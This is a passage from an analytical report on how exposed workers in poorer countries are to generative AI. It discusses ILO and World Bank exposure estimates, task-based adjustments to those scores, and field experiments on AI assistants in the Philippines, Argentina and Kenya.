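Exposure figures record a worker's occupation but not the customer's location, so they miss the risk from AI adoption abroad. A call-centre agent in Manila who serves an American bank has the same score as one who serves a Philippine bank, but the first can lose the job as soon as the American bank changes its system, however slowly AI spreads in the Philippines. Freelancers and call-centre agents also have to be online to work, so the digital divide does not protect them.

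Outsourced office work, including call centres, customer support and data processing, has been an important source of jobs in India and in the Philippines, where it employs about 1.3 million people. AI can help these workers as well as replace them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, whom the World Bank cites, found that customer-support agents with an AI assistant got 15 per cent more done. But if each agent handles 15 per cent more calls and the total number of calls stays the same, a call centre needs about 13 per cent fewer agents. Cheaper service could bring in enough new business to offset this, and some of the studies the World Bank reviewed suggest that AI could increase outsourcing.

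Hiring in South Asia points towards the pessimistic view. The World Bank estimates that generative AI has cut monthly job listings there by about 20 per cent in the white-collar occupations that are most exposed and easiest to replace, compared with 1.6 per cent across all jobs. The fall was larger at firms with close ties to the world economy, such as local branches of multinationals, than at purely local ones. Job listings don't measure employment directly, but the pattern is consistent with foreign companies bringing AI's effects with them.

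### Has disruption come first?

The ILO describes *Disruption without Dividend?* as a background study for the *World Development Report 2026*. The report uses the study's exposure data but is far more optimistic. In the press release, *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), the World Bank stresses that AI could automate 4.5 per cent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2 per cent in high-income ones. It could make workers more productive in 16.2 per cent of jobs in the poorer group and 18.7 per cent in the richer one. By these figures, developing countries have few jobs to lose to automation and could see productivity gains in nearly as large a share of jobs as rich countries. Gmyrek and colleagues find the same contrast when they look at occupations alone, but they use data on internet and computer access to argue that the gains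 will come late.

Evidence on hiring so far supports the World Bank's view. Its report cites an analysis by Huang and co-authors of online job postings in 84 economies from 2021 to 2025. After ChatGPT's release, postings for jobs that AI can easily replace fell markedly in high-income countries. In the other countries, the effect was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The World Bank attributes this difference to slower adoption of AI in those countries, which has meant fewer job losses but also fewer new jobs. However, online postings are a poor guide to hiring in countries where few employers advertise online, and the data end in 2025, before the more capable AI agents of 2026.

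The second half of the argument, that the benefits will arrive slowly, has better support. The World Bank expects AI to raise productivity more than twice as much in advanced economies as in developing ones if current patterns continue, and attributes about two-thirds of the difference to wider adoption in advanced economies.

The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the one in the study's title. Disruption has come early for people in poorer countries who do office work for foreign clients, but most other workers there have seen neither disruption nor benefit on a large scale. This partly reconciles Gmyrek's view with that of Demombynes and colleagues, who expect slower disruption overall, because a country can have little disruption in total even if a few good jobs are heavily disrupted.

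### The case for connectivity

If poor access protects some clerks, connecting everyone would remove that protection, but a rough calculation shows that it would still be worthwhile. In the 2023 figures for low-income countries, 0.4 per cent of jobs have automation potential and 10.4 per cent have augmentation potential. If half the workers in each category were offline, connecting them all would expose another 0.2 per cent of workers to automation and give another 5.2 per cent a chance to benefit. Leaving people offline would also do nothing to protect clerks whose customers are abroad.

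The ILO and the World Bank call for investment in connections and skills, and the World Bank puts electricity first. In 2024, 32 per cent of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa had no regular power and 68 per cent had no consistent internet access. The World Bank and its partners aim to bring electricity to 300 million people in the region by 2030 through their Mission 300 programme. The low use of ChatGPT among people already online suggests that cables and power lines alone will not be enough. In the 2024 study, Gmyrek and colleagues also recommended giving firms stronger reasons to use digital technology, for example through more competition.

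The best evidence that internet connections create jobs in Africa predates generative AI. In *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa* (2019), Jonas Hjort and Jonas Poulsen studied 12 countries as undersea internet cables reached the coast. They compared employment in places connected to the land network, which got faster internet, with places that were not connected. Employment rose in the connected places, including among less educated people, with little sign that jobs had moved from elsewhere. In some countries, they also found that more firms started and exports grew.

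These results make a strong case for faster internet, independent of AI. But most of the new jobs were in higher-skilled occupations, and many of the jobs now most exposed to generative AI are skilled office jobs, so a cable laid today may not create as many of them.

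## How the same occupation differs between rich and poor countries

The same occupation can involve different tasks in different countries, but the exposure scores assume that the tasks are the same everywhere. An accountant who keeps paper ledgers and fills in standard forms has less use for a language model than one who builds spreadsheets and writes reports for clients. Lewandowski, Madoń and Park (2025), in *Workers' Exposure to AI Across Development Stages*, found that such differences within occupations greatly affect each country's exposure. In the last part of their 2026 study, Gmyrek and colleagues adjust the scores for the tasks workers do in each country.

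### Surveys of tasks at work

Gmyrek and colleagues used questions from two surveys about how often people do various things at work. For 31 middle- and high-income countries, they used PIAAC, the OECD survey also used for the Latin American estimates. For 15 poorer countries, they used STEP, a World Bank survey of urban workers with similar questions, conducted between 2012 and 2016. They built four measures, shown here with the PIAAC questions used for each.

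| Measure | What the survey asks |
|---|---|
| Computer use | Whether the worker uses a computer at work |
| Routine manual | How often the job involves physical work for a long period |
| Non-routine analytical | How often the worker reads eight kinds of text, and how often a problem takes at least 30 minutes to solve |
| Non-routine interpersonal | How often the worker shares information, sells, persuades, negotiates, teaches, advises or plans other people's work |

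The measures' labels are broader than the questions behind them. The analytical measure is mostly about reading, and the manual measure comes from a single question about physical effort, which does not cover whether the work is repetitive.

Workers in high-income countries use computers more, do more analytical and interpersonal work, and do less manual work than workers elsewhere at the same level of exposure. Analytical work also increases from exposure gradient 1 to gradient 3 in high-income countries, but stays low and fairly flat in middle-income countries.

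The comparison leaves out the poorest countries. *Reproducibility package for Disruption Without Dividend?* (Segura Jimenez, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) lists the STEP files used in the study. They include Ghana, Kenya, Laos and the Chinese province of Yunnan, but no country that the World Bank now classes as low-income. Mali and Guinea-Bissau, where the digital divide is very wide, are missing. The most detailed data, with 4-digit occupations, cover only seven countries, all high-income.

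### Turning tasks into new scores

To adjust the scores, Gmyrek and colleagues averaged exposure and tasks within broad "2-digit" groups of occupations, such as customer service clerks. They then fitted one model to all 46 countries:

exposure = f₁(computer use) + f₂(routine manual) + f₃(non-routine analytical) + f₄(non-routine interpersonal) + error

Each f is a smooth curve fitted to the data, so exposure can rise with analytical work up to a point and then level off. The model predicts a group's exposure from its tasks, and this prediction becomes the group's new score in that country. The country's adjusted exposure is the average of these scores, weighted by employment.

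Suppose clerks have an exposure score of 0.50 in every country, but in one country they work at a computer all day and in another they mostly handle paper. Across occupations, jobs with more computer use tend to have higher exposure, so the model might adjust the score to 0.55 for the first group and 0.42 for the second.

The adjusted scores rise more steeply with national income than the original ones. Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka fall in the ranking, while Japan and Singapore rise. Gmyrek and colleagues conclude that standard measures probably overstate exposure in poorer countries. They did not re-sort the adjusted occupations into gradients, because that requires the spread of task scores as well as the mean. They therefore give no adjusted share of exposed jobs for each income group.

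More exposed occupations use computers more, and within an occupation, workers in richer countries use computers more. A model that scores jobs by their tasks will therefore almost inevitably raise exposure scores in rich countries and lower them in poor ones, making the slope between national income and exposure steeper. The size of the change depends on the assumption that a difference in tasks between two countries' clerks affects exposure as much as the same difference between two occupations. The study cannot test this assumption because its data don't measure whether AI can do less of a clerk's work when the clerk handles paper instead of using a computer.

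Part of the "task" adjustment also counts the digital divide a second time, now measured by computers at work. If a clerk writes letters by hand, AI could still draft them, but the office lacks the equipment.

### How much rests on computer use?

In the STEP countries, computer use matters even more than the formula suggests. Gmyrek and colleagues used PIAAC to estimate how each kind of task varies with computer use, as a straight line (task = α + β × computer use). They then applied that line to STEP workers' answers about computers, instead of using their answers about reading, thinking or dealing with people. For these 15 countries, the four measures therefore contain no more information than computer use alone. If accountants in Ghana rarely use a computer, the method gives them a low analytical score however much analysis they do.

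Caunedo, Keller and Shin (2023) introduced the method in *Technology and the Task Content of Jobs across the Development Spectrum* because most STEP questions allow only yes or no, whereas PIAAC has a finer scale. Many STEP respondents also skipped the questions about reading (38 per cent on average, 63 per cent in Ghana and 56 per cent in Sri Lanka). Fewer than 0.1 per cent skipped the questions about computers, which have the same wording in both surveys.

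Caunedo and colleagues also found that their predicted measures correlated strongly with measures built from the raw STEP answers, except for work with the hands. The results changed little when they let the line differ between occupations or with national income. These checks make it unlikely that the general pattern is an artefact. They are less reassuring about individual countries, because most people in Ghana and Sri Lanka, two of the three countries that fall in the ranking, did not answer the reading questions.

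The age of the data probably exaggerates the gap. Comparing Ghana in the early 2010s with Singapore in 2023 captures a decade of change as well as a difference in income. Lewandowski and colleagues compared two rounds of PIAAC for 13 high-income countries and found that exposure rose in all but Hungary, mainly because more workers used computers. Office work in Accra has presumably changed since 2013 too. The lack of rural workers probably makes the gap look smaller than it is, since a village shopkeeper or clerk is less likely to have a computer than one in the capital.

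### A similar result by another method

Lewandowski and colleagues started from Felten's index. Using American data, they estimated how 35 of its abilities relate to workers' answers to 18 PIAAC questions, such as how often they give presentations, calculate budgets or use spreadsheets. They then applied these relationships to individual workers in 53 countries, using data from PIAAC, STEP and a survey of Chinese cities, and used national statistics to predict exposure in 55 more countries.

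If each occupation has the same exposure everywhere, the average worker in the least developed countries in the sample is about 0.5 standard deviations less exposed than the average American worker. The gap grows to 0.8 when exposure is based on the tasks workers do in each country. Differences within occupations accounted for 78 per cent of the variation in exposure between countries and occupational structure for 31 per cent, with an overlap of −9 per cent.

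This is better evidence than the 2026 adjustment because it uses workers' answers about many tasks instead of inferring every task from computer use. However, it is not fully independent, since it uses the same surveys, with the same old data and urban samples. It also does not cover countries poorer than Kenya. The two studies agree, which makes the direction of the correction convincing but leaves its size uncertain.

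In this study, the share of workers who use a computer accounted for between 24 and 45 per cent of the variation in exposure between countries, depending on which other national characteristics the model included. Workers' education, literacy, age and sex together accounted for about 17 per cent. These are correlations, so they do not show how much exposure would rise if a country bought more computers.

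### Exposure and use in Europe

If tasks matter as much as job titles, exposure scores should predict AI use better in some countries than in others. Henseke (2026) tested this in *From Exposure to Adoption*, using a 2024 survey of about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries. Overall, 12 per cent used generative AI at work, with national rates ranging from under 3 per cent in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg. The rate was 1.5 per cent in the least exposed fifth of jobs and nearly 25 per cent in the most exposed fifth. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) reports that in Britain, too, AI use at work has been higher in jobs with higher exposure scores.

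Exposure scores are linked to actual AI use, but the strength of the link varies between countries. In Romania and Portugal it was close to zero, so even workers in highly exposed occupations rarely used AI. It was strongest where many workers used computers. Among countries with similar computer use, it was stronger where more workers received training and where jobs involved more abstract work, while GDP per worker made almost no difference. Henseke also found that, within the same occupation, exposure led to more AI use among people whose jobs involved more problem-solving and difficult decisions.

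This supports the idea that a single score for an occupation is misleading when tasks differ. But the survey took place mostly in early 2024, and use has grown quickly since. In the United States, Henseke notes, the share of workers using generative AI on the job rose from 26 per cent in late 2024 to 43 per cent in early 2026. The survey also measures whether workers use AI themselves, which is closer to augmentation than to automation, and it leaves out clerks whose employers have replaced their jobs with software.

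### Does the threat shrink as well?

The 2026 study bases its warning that disruption will come before the benefits on the standard, unadjusted scores. If those scores overstate what AI can do in poorer countries, they may overstate both the threat to office jobs and the benefit to other workers. Gmyrek and colleagues do not work out how the adjustment changes the warning, and they could not do so with the adjusted scores, which do not separate automation from augmentation.

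Clerks are probably the group for whom the correction matters least. In the estimates by Lewandowski and colleagues, exposure within an occupation varies most among managers, professionals and technicians. Clerical workers have the highest exposure at every income level, and it changes little with income except in the most advanced economies. Analytical work also does not seem to be what makes clerical jobs exposed. In the 2026 data, it peaks in gradients 2 and 3 and is lower in gradient 4, where much of the work follows set procedures. A shortage of analytical tasks in poorer countries would therefore reduce the scope for assisting professionals more than for replacing clerks. This favours the pessimistic argument, although it is an inference from two indices built in different ways.

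A trial in Ghana shows that software can take over office tasks even in a country whose adjusted score fell. In *AI for social good*, a review for the research network J-PAL, Marsheck reports that an automated tool screened applications from prospective teachers more effectively than people did, with or without AI assistance. Effectiveness was measured by how many of the chosen candidates received offers and were hired after interviews.

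On the other hand, a clerk who spends much of the day carrying files and dealing with visitors is harder to replace than the job title suggests. That protection lasts only until the office goes digital, and it does little against the "white-collar bypass" because new offices are likely to be digital from the start. The original scores may therefore be a better guide to future jobs than the adjusted ones.

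### The case for investing in skills

Gmyrek and colleagues argue that generative AI could upgrade some jobs in poorer countries by giving more workers access to expertise. A nurse or a junior accountant could handle cases that now need someone more experienced, which would be especially valuable where experts are scarce. They cite a paper on this subject by Gmyrek and Winkler, *Technology, Expertise and Economic Development*, as forthcoming in 2026, but it does not appear to have come out yet. They also warn that AI can help less with jobs that involve little analytical work.

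*Generative AI at Work*, by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, provides some of the best evidence for the hopeful view. It covers 5,172 customer-support agents, some in the Philippines, whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. Less experienced agents became faster and better, while the most skilled became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. The assistant also improved English fluency, particularly among agents outside the United States, which matters for countries that sell services abroad.

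*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI also helps people with less schooling. In an online experiment in late 2025, 1,174 Argentine adults received an email from a fictional boss about a business problem. They had to study several sources, diagnose the problem and propose a solution, and a randomly chosen group could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1. The more educated participants outscored the less educated by 0.55 standard deviations without the assistant and by 0.14 with it, so AI closed about three-quarters of the gap.

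Some of the benefit remained after participants stopped using the assistant. On follow-up questions answered without AI, less educated participants who had used the assistant did 0.17 standard deviations better than those who had not, though they still trailed the more educated group by 0.20.

The Argentine result is encouraging, but the experiment gave everyone the same analytical task. In an ordinary workplace, an employer may never give such a task to someone without a degree. AI can make workers capable of more demanding work, but they benefit only if employers reorganise jobs to include that work. Participants also needed a personal computer, and Cruces and colleagues found this somewhat harder to arrange for the less educated group.

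An experiment in Kenya had less encouraging results. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, recruited 640 small business owners and gave a random half of them an adviser built on GPT-4. The adviser ran from May to November 2023 on WhatsApp, so users did not need a computer. Four-fifths of the participants had never used generative AI, according to *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

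The journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no statistically significant average effect on revenue and profit. Owners whose businesses had been doing poorly did nearly 10 per cent worse because of the adviser, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15 per cent. The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but chose to act on different parts of it.

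These experiments suggest that AI helps less skilled people most when the task is well defined and the answer is easy to use. It helps them less, and can harm them, when they must judge which of several plausible suggestions suits their own business. This judgement matters a great deal in poorer countries, where many people work for themselves. Current models are much better than the GPT-4 of 2023 and would probably give better advice, but owners would still have to choose which advice to follow.

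More tailored help may avoid the problem. Marsheck reports that new sellers on a Chinese e-commerce site earned more when an AI tool used their sales data to choose training materials for them. But these sellers were compared with sellers who received no training, so the result does not show how much the AI added.

The case for teaching judgement and the work itself is therefore stronger than the case for teaching people to use a chatbot. Training alone will not be enough where offices lack computers or jobs involve little analysis. It is also unclear whether a government with a limited budget should put skills or equipment first. In most of the models by Lewandowski and colleagues, computer use explains more of the differences between countries than human capital does, but human capital explains more when the models include national measures of the quality of schooling.

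Experiments inside firms in poor countries could help to settle this, but few exist. *Generative AI and Productivity in the Global South*, a trial registered by researchers at LMU Munich and the business school ESSEC, is due to run from July 2026 to the end of 2027. Some groups of office workers at a large financial organisation in Uganda will get an AI tool that helps them make decisions, while others will work as before.
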